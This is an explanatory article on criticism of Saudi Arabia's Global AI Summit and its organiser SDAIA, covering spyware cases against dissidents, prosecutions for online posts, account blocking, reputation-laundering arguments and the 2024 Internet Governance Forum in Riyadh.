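# Criticism of Saudi Arabia's Global AI Summit over human rights, surveillance and reputation

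## The summit, its organiser and its critics

The Global AI Summit, usually shortened to GAIN, is a government conference on artificial intelligence in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the state body that leads national AI policy, has organised three editions, in 2020, 2022 and 2024, and plans a fourth for September 2027. Ministers, technology companies, investors and researchers attend. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs SDAIA's board and has been the summit's patron.

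Critics of Saudi technology conferences argue that a state which imprisons people for online posts, and reportedly uses spyware against dissidents, gains respectability by hosting debates about responsible technology. They also complain that these events offer little on the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Much of the published criticism, however, concerns the UN's annual Internet Governance Forum, which met in Riyadh in December 2024 (IGF 2024), and some concerns Saudi AI policy more broadly. Most of it is not about GAIN and does not necessarily apply to it.

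### Three editions

SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, announced the summit in 2019 on the sidelines of the Future Investment Initiative (FII), the Riyadh investment conference that the press calls "Davos in the Desert". Eye of Riyadh (2019) carried the announcement, which set the first edition for 30 and 31 March 2020 and promised both an exchange of knowledge among experts and an event that would "highlight Saudi Arabia's ambitions to become a leader in AI technology". SDAIA was open about the summit's promotional purpose. The OECD's *Global AI Summit* (2025), an entry in an international register of AI policies, contains a later description from a Saudi contact point that instead emphasises "a more equitable and sustainable world for all".

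The summit did not take place in March as planned. Saudipedia's *Global AI Summit* (2025), an entry in a Saudi online encyclopedia, dates the first edition to 21 and 22 October 2020. SDAIA ran it jointly with the secretariat of Saudi Arabia's G20 presidency, according to Eye of Riyadh's *Inaugural Global Ai Summit Opens* (2020). They held it online, which Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to launch national strategy at AI summit* (2020) attributes to the pandemic. The government launched its national strategy for data and AI at the summit. The strategy's targets for 2030 include a place among the top fifteen countries in AI, more than 20,000 specialists and about 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) of investment, according to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025).

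The second summit, a three-day event in Riyadh, ended on 15 September 2022. PR Newswire's press release *The Global AI Summit Wraps Up in Riyadh* (2022) claimed more than 15,000 participants and more than 200 speakers. A summary by the business-services firm Sovereign Group, *Global AI Summit wraps up in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia*, repeats those figures and also reports more than 40 partnerships and memorandums of understanding. At the summit, SDAIA unveiled its AI Ethics Principles, a guide to building ethical considerations into AI systems from design to deployment.

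SDAIA reported much larger figures for the third edition, held on 10–12 September 2024. Its press release, PR Newswire's *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action to Guarantee AI Innovation* (2024), lists more than 30,000 delegates, more than 450 speakers from 100 countries and over 80 agreements and memorandums, with signatories including Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia. On the opening day, the organisers forecast 20,000 people in the hall and 25 million online, according to Arab News' *Third edition of Global AI Summit launches in Riyadh* (2024). The press release later reported 3.7 million live-stream views.

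The attendance figure of 30,000 may well be right, but it comes from the organiser, and there seems to be no independent count. *Riyadh AI goals require colossal mindset and capital shift* (2024), an article in the business magazine MEED, said only that thousands were attending. The trade magazine Traffic Technology Today reported "over 400 delegates", but it probably meant speakers.

### What SDAIA does besides hold summits

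A royal decree created SDAIA on 30 August 2019, and the authority answers directly to the prime minister. Ajel News' *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019) listed eight board members. Four held economic or technology portfolios, and the other four were the interior minister, the national security adviser, the chief of General Intelligence and the head of State Security. The security services were therefore represented from the start, though the membership may have changed since.

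Conference delegates see SDAIA mostly in its policy role. ITU's *The Future of AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a session page from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes SDAIA as leading the kingdom's AI strategy and governance. SDAIA wrote the AI Ethics Principles, which make it their regulatory, supervisory and enforcement authority, according to Morrison Foerster's *Saudi Arabia*, a law firm guide. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Spearheads Saudi Arabia's AI Transformation and Ethical Innovation* reports that it also certifies companies that sell AI services.

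SDAIA is also the country's privacy regulator, although the statute does not name it. The official English text on the Saudi investment ministry's website, MISA's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), lets the Council of Ministers choose the "competent authority". According to the law firm guide Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties* (2024), SDAIA was to hold the role for the law's first two years, after which it might pass to the National Data Management Office. That office is part of SDAIA, so the role would stay within the organisation. In April 2026, more than two years after the law became enforceable, Arab News' *Saudi AI authority to boost global data protection efforts* (2026) still described SDAIA as overseeing the law, and reported that SDAIA had joined the Global Privacy Assembly, the international forum of data protection authorities.

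Alsubaie reported in *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement* that the regulator had issued 48 decisions in a year against organisations that had broken the law. But the law lets public bodies process personal data without consent, or collect it from someone other than the person concerned, if they need it for security purposes. Controllers, who decide why and how to process data, must also refuse people access to their own records if disclosure would threaten security or harm the kingdom's reputation. The reputation exemption is more unusual than the security exemptions, which many countries' privacy laws also contain.

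SDAIA also runs systems itself, mostly through its National Information Center. The interior ministry set up the center in 1979. From 2017 until August 2019 it served the Presidency of State Security, the domestic security agency, then moved to the newly founded SDAIA, according to Eye of Riyadh's directory entry *The National Information Center (NIC)*. Saudipedia's *National Information Center* (2021) calls it SDAIA's operational arm and lists what it operates and develops: the Absher platform for government services, the government cloud, the national login system Nafath, and a National Data Bank that draws on more than 240 government systems. SDAIA's *Service Level Agreement* for Nafath confirms that SDAIA is the provider, offers biometric verification around the clock and directs complaints to an address at the center.

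SDAIA organises a global summit on trustworthy AI while also holding the population's login data and enforcing the privacy law that covers it. The center's director, Esam Alwagait, gave the closing remarks at GAIN in 2022 and 2024. This overlap is not evidence of misuse, but it means that SDAIA would be the regulator for complaints about data in its own systems, and that criticism of Saudi state data practices is partly criticism of the summit's organiser.

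### The fourth edition moves to 2027

In November 2025 SDAIA set the fourth summit for 15–17 September 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's AI authority announces details of 2026 GAIN summit* (2025). It promoted the summit with a pavilion at the Barcelona mobile industry fair in spring 2026 and, according to GCC Business News' *GAIN showcases Saudi Arabia's AI vision at MWC Barcelona 2026* (2026), took on HUMAIN as a partner. HUMAIN is an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025.

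On 6 August 2026, less than six weeks before the summit was due to open, SDAIA postponed it to 7–9 September 2027. According to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026), SDAIA said the summit's international partners had jointly requested the change to allow further consultation on the programme, because AI was developing so fast.

Other large events in the kingdom also slipped to 2027. On 19 October the organisers of FII postponed that year's conference. *Saudi Arabia postpones its 'Davos in the Desert' conference after attacks* (Azhari, Maccioni and colleagues, 2026) linked the decision to strikes by Yemen's Houthi movement that had killed at least 18 people at Riyadh's airport, and to a wider war that had already disrupted conference calendars in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Four days later, Arab News reported in *Saudi Arabia postpones UN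 World Data Forum and Saudi Statistics Forum* (2026) that those two events had been postponed too.

The timing of GAIN's postponement fits poorly with the war as its cause. SDAIA moved GAIN more than ten weeks before the FII Institute postponed its own event, and Azhari and colleagues date the deadly attacks on the kingdom to the weeks before 19 October. Asharq Al-Awsat's *DeepFest Highlights Saudi Arabia's Next Phase of AI Adoption on Third Day* (2026) reported that an SDAIA executive was on stage in early September at DeepFest, an AI event that ran alongside the LEAP technology show. The war may still have played a part, since official explanations do not always mention it. When the FII Institute announced its new dates, its chief executive spoke of international participation, visibility and impact, while Xinhua's *FII Institute reschedules 10th Future Investment Initiative to Oct. 2027*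 (2026) itself attributed the original postponement to regional tensions.

More tellingly, SDAIA hosted the fourth UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (the UNESCO forum) in Riyadh the week GAIN had vacated. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026) dated the forum to 14–17 September. The opening ceremony took place on the 15th, the day GAIN would have begun. Alghamdi told delegates that countries should share common principles while fitting their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). SDAIA is unlikely to have brought UNESCO's delegations to Riyadh in mid-September if it thought the city too dangerous. Foreign companies deciding in July whether to travel may have judged the risk differently, and the public evidence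 does not show what part, if any, the war played in the decision.

### Who the critics are, and what they criticise

Two of the most persistent critics, ALQST and the European Saudi Organisation for Human Rights (ESOHR), work only on Saudi Arabia. ALQST, a London group, documents arrests and trials in the kingdom. ESOHR tracks executions and repression and holds a yearly conference for victims of Saudi abuses. Two digital rights organisations, Access Now and SMEX, focus on the technology. Access Now campaigns worldwide, and SMEX, based in Beirut, covers the Arab region.

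The remaining three are large general organisations. Human Rights Watch investigates abuses worldwide. Freedom House, in Washington, rates countries on political rights and civil liberties. It finds that the Saudi monarchy restricts almost all of both, according to The African Mirror's *Saudi Arabia has big AI ambitions*. In a briefing for businesses, Amnesty International (2021) named surveillance, data gathering and "smart cities" among six human rights risks for companies with Saudi interests.

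The published criticism has varied targets. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia calls for humanitarian AI after tightening screws on rights protesters* is about IGF 2024. It reports the incredulity of activists campaigning to free people jailed for criticising the state on social media. *Saudi Arabia's Hypocrisy* (2024), by ADHRB, a group that campaigns on Bahrain and its neighbours, is also about IGF 2024. SMEX discusses AI investment across the Gulf and uses IGF 2024 as its Saudi example. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights's *In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind* (2025) discusses HUMAIN, which would later partner with GAIN, but does not discuss the summit.

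Simple searches in English and Arabic turned up no rights group's statement on the 2020, 2022 or 2024 edition. This is weak evidence that rights groups said nothing, especially about the 2022 edition or in Arabic, because such searches could easily miss a short statement or a social media post. But they would probably have turned up signs of a campaign as large as the one around IGF 2024. One likely explanation is the difference between the events. The UN chooses where its forum meets and invites civil society to take part, so activists had both a decision to contest and a reason to attend. GAIN is a Saudi government event with a trade show attached, and nobody outside the kingdom decides where it takes place.

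The most pointed published remark about GAIN itself appeared in a trade magazine. Traffic Technology Today covered the 2024 edition mainly for its sessions on transport data. Its report also described a platform from Tahakom, a company backed by the sovereign wealth fund. The system detects traffic offences and other breaches of Saudi law, and it uses behavioural analytics to predict what pedestrians and drivers will do next. At the same summit, early adopters of SDAIA's ethics principles received medals, and several of them were also sponsors. The article ends by leaving open whether GAIN will "dispel concerns about potential involvement of AI in human rights abuses". The reporter, who had visited the exhibition, was expressing a doubt, and the article documents no abuse.

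Other coverage was friendlier. MEED's reporter teased the organisers about their showmanship, and about an audience of suppliers and venture capitalists enthralled by John Lennon's "Imagine", but was struck by how many Saudi women staffed and visited the stands. Alexa Parks, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, was more positive still in GZERO Media's *Saudi Arabia plays host to AI world*. Parks thought the Saudis were doing a "decent job" of becoming an AI power, and called the presence of so many leading technology companies "a real victory for Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions".

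GZERO Media is an affiliate of Eurasia Group, so Parks's opinion was not independent of the publication, and Parks was judging the list of partners before the summit's results were known. Parks was also assessing whether the strategy works, which is not the question the rights groups ask, and even counted authoritarian government as an advantage because it allows quick policymaking and long-term investment. A campaigner at ALQST could agree with that whole assessment and object because of it.

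## Surveillance and punishment of online dissent

ALQST's founder, Yahya Assiri, is suing Saudi Arabia in London for hacking his phones. Critics often group such targeted spying with mass monitoring through cameras and government apps, and with prosecution for online posts. There is strong evidence of the targeted spying and the prosecutions, but none of it involves AI or SDAIA. SDAIA runs some of the systems that could monitor the whole population, but there is little public evidence that the state has used them against dissidents.

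### Spying on individuals

Pegasus is spyware that lets its operator copy everything on a phone, track its location, record calls and switch on the microphone and camera. Its maker, the Israeli company NSO Group, says it sells only to state bodies. In August 2018 Amnesty's technologists revealed that someone had used Pegasus to target Assiri and an Amnesty staff member, according to Amnesty International's *UK court says activist can pursue spyware case against Saudi Arabia* (2024).

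The best-documented case is that of Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist who has lived in Britain since 2003 and criticises the royal family on YouTube. In June 2018 he clicked on links in three text messages disguised as a newspaper offer, a DHL delivery notice and a news alert. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later examined his two iPhones. Both had enough storage and a working connection, but neither could install system updates, which the Pegasus spyware blocks to protect itself.

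Marczak had already mapped 1,091 servers that relayed Pegasus traffic and sorted them into 36 groups, assuming that each served one government customer. The links in al-Masarir's messages led to a group that Marczak called KINGDOM. All six of its publicly described targets were clearly connected to Saudi Arabia, and no other Pegasus operator seemed to be pursuing Saudi targets at the time. The High Court's judgment of 26 January, *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026), found "a compelling basis" for concluding that the kingdom or its agents directed or authorised the hacking. The judge also held the kingdom responsible for an assault on al-Masarir in London that August. The damages came to £3,025,662.83, according to al-Masarir's solicitors, Leigh Day (2026).

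Saudi Arabia did not defend the case at that stage, so nobody cross-examined Marczak or offered another explanation, and the attribution has not been tested at a full trial. But the kingdom had contested the attribution in 2022, with two witness statements from its solicitor and none from anyone with direct knowledge. A different judge rejected its arguments and found that the kingdom was probably responsible. It then sought to appeal only on immunity, not on the findings of fact.

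Saudi Arabia denies such spying. In July 2021, after an international media investigation into Pegasus, an unnamed official told the state news agency that the allegations were untrue and that the kingdom's policies did not condone such practices. NSO's chief executive had earlier refused to confirm or deny a sale to the kingdom. The High Court accepted that the kingdom bought Pegasus in 2017.

Assiri's case has not gone as far. He says the kingdom hacked his devices between 2018 and 2020 with Pegasus and spyware from a second Israeli company, QuaDream. According to ALQST (2024), the High Court allowed him on 11 October 2024 to serve his claim through diplomatic channels, which meant it considered the case arguable. He has offered to withdraw the claim if the authorities release prisoners of conscience.

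There seems to be no later ruling in Assiri's case, but the UK Supreme Court has since strengthened his position. On 27 July 2026, in a case against Bahrain, it held that a foreign state has no immunity when its spyware causes personal injury through acts in Britain, even if the operator is abroad. *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States* (Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk, 2026) lists Assiri's claim among those facing the same immunity question and notes that the exception covers only death, personal injury and damage to tangible property. Assiri is suing for misuse of private information, harassment and interference with his phones, so he will probably still have to show one of those kinds of harm.

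The hacking, as the High Court described it, did not depend on AI. SDAIA did not yet exist in June 2018, when al-Masarir received the messages. The head of General Intelligence later sat on its first board, but that does not connect SDAIA to the hacking.

### Cameras, apps and the security exemption

Mass monitoring is harder to assess, because the same equipment has many ordinary uses. In February 2024 Alat, a manufacturing company owned by the sovereign wealth fund, announced a $200 million partnership with Dahua, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. The United States had put Dahua on a trade blacklist in 2019 over its alleged role in surveilling Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The deal shows that a Saudi state company was willing to work with a firm with that history, but not that anyone has used a Dahua camera to find a dissident.

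Tahakom's predictive traffic platform, shown at GAIN in 2024, comes closer to the AI surveillance that critics fear. It looks for breaches of the law beyond traffic offences, which could include a very wide range of acts in a country where criticising the crown prince is a crime. However, there is no published example of anyone using it against a critic.

SDAIA's role is clearest in the state apps. Absher, its platform for government services, drew international criticism in 2019 because men could use it to grant or withdraw permission for female relatives to travel. Putting these guardianship rules into software did not require AI. Later that year, the government allowed women aged 21 and over to travel without a guardian's consent. SDAIA launched Tawakkalna in 2020 to issue permits for leaving home during pandemic curfews, then turned it into a general app for identity documents and public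 services.

Apps like these can link a person's verified identity to their documents and travel. The published accounts of the prosecutions described below do not mention data from either app.

Saudi law would do little to stop the security agencies from using such data. Article 6 of the privacy law exempts public bodies whenever processing is "required for security purposes". SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles are guidance and cannot override a statutory power. The United Arab Emirates has a similar gap. Its 2021 data protection law does not cover personal data held by security and judicial authorities, and its AI ethics guidelines are voluntary.

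Democracies make comparable exceptions. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for national security. But democracies usually have courts and regulators that can rule against the government. In its 2025 internet freedom ratings, Freedom House gave Saudi Arabia 0 out of 4 for the independence of its technology regulators and 0 out of 6 for laws and courts that protect free expression online.

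### How a post becomes a crime

Prosecutors use two laws against ordinary posts. The Anti-Cybercrime Law covers material "prejudicial to public order and religious values", according to a charge against the aid worker Abdulrahman al-Sadhan published by ALQST. Such a charge doesn't require a threat or a call to violence. The counterterrorism law carries heavier penalties, up to death. Article 30 covers describing the king or crown prince "in a way that undermines religion or justice", and other articles cover supporting a terrorist ideology and publishing false news. The Specialized Criminal Court, a counterterrorism tribunal, hears many of these cases.

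Mohammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, had two accounts on X with ten followers between them. Security forces arrested him outside his home in Mecca in June 2022, and he had no lawyer for nearly a year. In July 2023 a court convicted him under four articles of the counterterrorism law and sentenced him to death. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed the court documents and found that the evidence consisted of his tweets, retweets and YouTube activity. On X, he mostly reposted well-known critics of the government. The court held that publishing on a global platform made the crime worse. Al-Ghamdi's brother, a government critic in exile in Britain, believes the authorities passed the sentence to spite him after failing to bring him back to Saudi Arabia.

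The crown prince acknowledged the sentence in a Fox News interview that September. "Shamefully, it's true," he said, and he blamed bad laws that his government was working to change. The New Arab quotes him as saying that the cabinet had only 150 lawyers to handle more than 1,000 changes, and that he could not tell a judge to ignore the law. He also hoped that a later stage of the trial might end differently, according to Al-Monitor (2023).

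Human Rights Watch replied that the government had reissued the counterterrorism law in 2017, after the crown prince's rise to power. The point about judges is also weaker than it sounds, because the government could have sought a lighter penalty without interfering with any judge. The public prosecutor had sought the maximum penalty on every charge, and the prosecution service reports directly to the king.

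On 24 September 2024, the court's appeals chamber replaced the death sentence with 30 years in prison, according to Amnesty International. A UN working group has found al-Ghamdi's detention arbitrary and called for his release, according to *Ignoring UN Experts’ Decision*, a statement by the Saudi rights group SANAD. He was still in prison as of 6 June 2026, according to *Mohammed Al-Ghamdi* (2026), a case file by the rights group HuMENA, and there is no report of his release since.

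Saudi authorities arrested Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, in January 2021 over tweets supporting women's rights. Courts sentenced her to six years in prison, then 34, then 27. On 25 September 2024 a court cut the term to four years, with four more suspended, and she left prison on 10 February 2025, according to Amnesty International. Freedom House says she also received an eight-year travel ban, which will prevent her from finishing her degree in Britain.

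Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness trainer, posted under feminist hashtags and shared pictures of herself without an abaya, the loose robe that Saudi women traditionally wear in public. The charges against her under the cybercrime law included going to the shops without an abaya and posting the pictures on Snapchat. The court sentenced her to 11 years in prison in January 2024. In August 2025 it replaced this with five years in prison and a five-year travel ban. Several embassy officials attended the August hearing, and ALQST says the authorities had not allowed such attendance for several years. She is due for release in 2027, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Manahel Al-Otaibi*.

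Al-Sadhan, who worked for the Saudi Red Crescent, has had no reduction in his sentence. The secret police arrested him in March 2018 over satirical tweets, and his family heard nothing for almost two years. In April 2021 the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. His present situation is unclear. PEN America's *Abdulrahman Al-Sadhan* says that in March 2026 he had no contact with his family and his exact whereabouts were unknown. HuMENA's *Abdulrahman al-Sadhan* (2026) places him in al-Ha'ir prison near Riyadh, with intermittent, monitored contact. Both say he is still in custody.

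Courts have shortened several of the most notorious sentences, but prosecutions continue. In June 2025 the authorities executed Turki al-Jasser, an online journalist convicted of terrorism and treason over his publications. In May 2026 the media regulator said it had questioned 49 citizens about 68 alleged violations on social media, according to Civicus Monitor's *Saudi Arabia Cracks Down on Online Critics* (2026). The posts were complaints that state-owned companies had hired underqualified foreigners for senior jobs.

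The government sometimes answers outside criticism of these cases. UN experts wrote to it on 15 December 2025 about the retrial and new long sentence of Mohammed al-Bajadi, a human rights defender, and the government replied on 29 January 2026. The reply was awaiting translation when the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders published a summary of the experts' letter.

### The appeals of 2024

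On 6 September 2024, more than 40 organisations called on Saudi Arabia to free everyone it held for peaceful expression online. GAIN opened in Riyadh four days later, but the appeal was tied to the 2024 Internet Governance Forum, then 100 days away. Amnesty, one of the signatories, also wanted public assurances that nobody at the forum would face detention, harassment or surveillance, according to Amnesty International UK's *40 NGOs call on Saudi authorities to release imprisoned online critics*.

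The rulings that reduced al-Ghamdi's and al-Shehab's sentences came less than three weeks later. SANAD credits international pressure with sparing al-Ghamdi's life. That is plausible, but the pressure had been building for over a year and the crown prince had himself hoped for a different result, so the timing alone does not show that the September appeal had much effect.

In a second appeal on 12 December, published by Human Rights Watch (2024), 21 groups said that the authorities had not met their demands. They welcomed the end of al-Ghamdi's death sentence but still gave al-Shehab's term as 27 years, eleven weeks after the court had cut it to four. She was still in prison, so the mistake does not weaken the complaint about her imprisonment, but it shows that campaigners' figures can be out of date.

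### Blocking critics' accounts

Saudi Arabia cannot easily arrest critics who live abroad, but it can have their websites and social media accounts blocked inside the kingdom. It has blocked ALQST's website since 2015. At the government's request, Meta made the Facebook accounts of ALQST, Assiri, the rights group Democratic Diwan and the researcher Abdullah Alaoudh unavailable in the kingdom from 30 April 2026. ALQST's *Meta blocks human rights accounts from reaching audiences in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a joint statement by 12 organisations, says Meta had restricted more than 100 Facebook and Instagram accounts since March for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. SANAD's *Three people arrested and freedom of expression further restricted in Saudi Arabia* cites Amnesty's figure for Saudi requests alone, which was 144 accounts and pages in April.

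Meta told the account holders that it was responding to a government request or a local legal requirement, and that it had considered the human rights implications. In its public reports, Meta cites the two countries' cybercrime laws and refers to content about regional conflicts. That subject has been sensitive since the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February. The organisations want Meta to publish the requests and its human rights assessments.

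X took no action on a similar request in May, but from 13 July it blocked access within the kingdom to at least 65 accounts, including those of ALQST, Assiri and the academic Madawi al-Rasheed. ALQST's *X joins list of platforms geo-blocking human rights accounts* (2026) reports that the account holders all received the same ruling from the Saudi public prosecution, which did not specify which posts had broken the law or offer a way to appeal. ALQST is not a neutral source, since its own account was blocked, but the notices from both companies support its main point that they acted at the government's request.

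Freedom House's 2025 ratings, which predate these blocks, gave Saudi Arabia 25 points out of 100 for internet freedom, 13 of them for access to the internet. The country scored 7 out of 35 on limits to content and 5 out of 40 on users' rights, with no points on whether state surveillance of the internet respects privacy.

### From this record to Saudi AI

This record is good evidence, though not proof, that Saudi Arabia would be willing to use AI for repression. The state has hacked critics in another country, and its courts have sentenced people to decades in prison for tweets that almost nobody read. The law could also allow such use, because the security exemption would cover AI systems too.

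There is no known case in which the authorities used AI to pick out a critic, identify an anonymous account or help secure a conviction. The evidence against al-Ghamdi was his own posts. Human Rights Watch does not explain how the authorities linked his accounts to him. An automated tool might have helped, but an informer or a seized phone would have been enough. The people who complained about foreign managers posted under a public hashtag, so an official could have found them with a simple search.

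The lack of a known case involving an AI tool is less reassuring than it would be in a country with open courts. Some trials were secret, and defendants had little or no access to lawyers, so the use of such a tool might never become public. Researchers could expose Pegasus because some of the infected phones were in London and Quebec, but they have no such access to a camera network in Riyadh.

Critics have a reasonable argument that AI could lead to more prosecutions. The state has to find posts before it can punish them, and language models can now read Arabic posts in bulk for very little money. A government that will prosecute a man with ten followers could use them to prosecute many more people. But a few severe sentences may already frighten most people into silence, in which case cheaper detection would have less effect than critics expect.

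Saudi security agencies therefore seem more likely than not to use AI against online critics, if they are not already doing so. The case against SDAIA is much weaker. SDAIA holds data that those agencies could want, and the law would let them process it without consent, but no public evidence shows that SDAIA has helped to pursue anyone for an online post. A court file that cited a camera match or Absher records would be such evidence.

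## The charge that the summits launder Saudi Arabia's reputation

AI-washing by a state means using AI conferences and the language of AI ethics to improve the state's reputation. (In business, the term means exaggerating how much a product uses AI.) No named group seems to have used the term about Saudi Arabia, but several make the accusation in other words. Access Now's *Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2024* (2024) accuses the Saudi authorities of using international forums "to white-wash their abuses". Freedom House's *Authoritarians Are Hijacking Global Tech Cooperation to Undermine Human Rights* (2024) calls Saudi Arabia's hosting of IGF 2024 an attempt to "sanitize its track record". Joey Shea, who researches Saudi Arabia for Human Rights Watch, called a Saudi investment conference in Miami "image laundering".

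Critics often add charges of hypocrisy and of normalisation, which means leading others to treat repression as acceptable. Freedom House's *Joint Statement* (2024), issued with partner groups, called it hypocritical to host a forum on human rights online while jailing people for what they post. That criticism would apply even if the forum did nothing for the kingdom's image. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now said the UN's choice of host "normalises" digital repression, according to Eco-Business' *Cradle of freedom?*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation report. A state could make repression seem acceptable in this way and still be unpopular.

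Ethics-washing is publishing ethical principles that do not bind the conduct they appear to govern, and it doesn't require a conference. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* reports this charge against the Gulf states' AI frameworks, including SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles, which rule out mass surveillance but have no legal force. Al Khatib makes a wider version of the charge in *AI for Good or Control?*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group. The essay argues that talk of "AI for good" across the Middle East and North Africa can legitimise systems that silence dissent.

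Every host country promotes itself, and there is nothing wrong with that. Promotion becomes AI-washing when an event presents the host as good at something it is accused of doing badly. A stand selling data-centre space in Riyadh is ordinary promotion, but a panel on AI and equality is much closer to AI-washing, because Saudi Arabia has jailed women for demanding equality.

### The argument applied to GAIN

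Critics argue that the Saudi state has a record of serious abuses and that the summit presents an image at odds with that record. They say that improving the state's image is the purpose of the event, or at least a foreseeable result, and that prominent guests make the image more believable. They conclude that these guests should stay away or use the platform to criticise their host.

At least one GAIN speaker has acted on this argument. In September 2022 Yeshimabeit Milner, who ran the American group Data for Black Lives, withdrew from a panel called "AI Through the Lens of Equality" shortly before she was due to speak. Salma al-Shehab's 34-year sentence for tweeting had become news the month before, and the campaign group SumOfUs had led a call to boycott the summit. Milner (2022) explained in *No Humans Involved* that she had accepted the invitation because she wanted to speak candidly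 about the harm algorithms do and learn more about technology companies' plans in the region. She then decided that her absence would have more influence. Middle East Eye covered her withdrawal. It is unclear whether any other speaker also withdrew.

The abuses are well documented, though the government disputes parts of the record. It says, for example, that the fitness trainer Manahel al-Otaibi was convicted of terrorist offences unrelated to her social media posts. The argument does not depend on any abuse by SDAIA itself, because the state hosts the summits.

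The panel on equality presented a contrary image, as did the organisers' claim in 2024 that the summit served "the Good of Humanity". But much of GAIN is a trade show. MEED reported that the top attractions in 2024 included the chassis of a luxury electric car and a dog-like robot carrying a thermal camera.

The claim about purpose is the weakest step. SDAIA has a commercial motive, since the 2024 summit produced dozens of agreements. GZERO Media described that edition as a chance for the government to assert itself as a regional and global power in AI. A government with a spotless human rights record would have good reasons to hold much the same event. But the commercial and reputational motives can coexist. Foreign companies and researchers are more willing to come to a country with a good reputation, which gives the government an economic reason to improve its own.

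In *Saudi Arabia Is Now Using Diplomacy, Like Sports, to Whitewash Its Image*, the historian Wight coined the word "diplomacywashing" for the kingdom's hosting of talks on the war in Ukraine in early 2025. Wight infers that publicity was the main aim because the Saudis played no discernible part in the negotiations and the war did not directly threaten their security. That reasoning does not apply to GAIN, which also has a commercial motive and where SDAIA sets out policies and signs contracts. Critics of GAIN therefore have a stronger case if they argue from the summit's effects than from its purpose.

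Guests lend credibility to different claims. When Microsoft signs an agreement at GAIN, it suggests that Saudi Arabia is a serious market for AI, which is true and has little to do with the courts. An academic who joins a panel on AI ethics lends support to a claim that critics dispute, so the reputational argument applies more strongly to a speaker like Milner than to a company selling chips. For the company, the more important question is probably whether its products will help the state repress people.

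It is also unclear that guests should stay away. One speaker's absence does the organisers little harm unless people hear about it. Speaking out at the summit would be dangerous for Saudi guests, and foreigners at a government event cannot count on the protection that a UN meeting is supposed to give. There is no good record of anyone speaking out at GAIN, but campaigners tried it at IGF 2024.

### The Internet Governance Forum of 2024

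In October 2023 more than 70 organisations asked the UN Secretary-General to reverse the decision to hold the forum in Saudi Arabia, according to ALQST's *Online hacks and censorship taint UN Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh* (2024). The UN did not change its decision, and its organising team told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that it had followed a standard process and that hosting "does not equal an endorsement of any country's policies". It saw the forum as an opportunity to bring its values into places where they face challenges.

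Some groups limited their participation. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and rights groups, refused to attend in person but hosted one session and took part in others. Its *GNI Statement* (2024) asked the UN to examine the human rights record of future hosts. It also acknowledged that the UN gives the forum so little money that few countries can afford to host it.

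#### The Riyadh AI Declaration

The Saudi government opened the forum with a declaration on AI, digital identity and online safety. Computer Weekly reported that the government wanted a global consensus on ethics to protect people from "unauthorised surveillance" powered by AI. "We are afraid of using technology," said Duaa Dhainy, a researcher at ESOHR. "So, how can they call for this agreement?"

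The published text promises less than that report suggests. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Riyadh Declaration* (2024) mentions unauthorised surveillance once, as a risk to personal data, but omits it from its principles, and describes itself as aspirational and not legally binding. Even a binding ban on "unauthorised" surveillance might not help a Saudi dissident much, because the security agencies could authorise their own. Elsewhere the ministry presented Absher, the state app that once let men control female relatives' travel, as a benchmark for online government. It also wanted everyone in the world to have access to a digital ID by 2030.

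Freedom House also argued, in its criticism of IGF 2024, that autocracies host forums and draft treaties to bring the rules of the internet closer to their own views. It cited Saudi support for the UN Cybercrime Convention. The declaration, however, looks more like publicity than an attempt to write global rules. It is non-binding, and the UN told Computer Weekly that Saudi Arabia had not tried to get other countries at the UN to back it and that the Secretary-General did not intend to seek their support either.

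#### What happened to the critics

At the forum, Human Rights Watch and ALQST held a workshop on the cybercrime treaty and the repression of dissidents abroad. Lina al-Hathloul, ALQST's head of advocacy, spoke by video because she feared arrest if she came in person. Her sister Loujain had gone to prison after campaigning for women's rights, and the family was still under a travel ban. The organisers put Lina's name card in front of an empty chair. Shea, the moderator, opened with a moment of silence for people detained in several countries over their online expression.

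According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Censors Criticism of Saudi Arabia at Internet Conference* (2025), the forum's secretariat deleted the recording from YouTube and took the transcript off its website on 19 December, then posted an edited version on 13 January. The edited version left out much of what al-Hathloul had said about Saudi prisoners and the laws that courts had used against them. Computer Weekly later found that the video seemed to have disappeared altogether.

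The secretariat cited a rule in its code of conduct and told Human Rights Watch that its decision was "non-appealable". Under the rule, participants should discuss issues rather than particular people or governments, and avoid personal attacks. The UN mentioned only the ban on personal attacks to Computer Weekly, and it is hard to see how a moment of silence for prisoners would break that ban. The rest of the rule could cover criticism of the Saudi government. But the workshop also used case studies from Latin America, and Human Rights Watch says the secretariat removed only the references to Saudi Arabia. If so, the secretariat either applied its rule selectively or was protecting the host.

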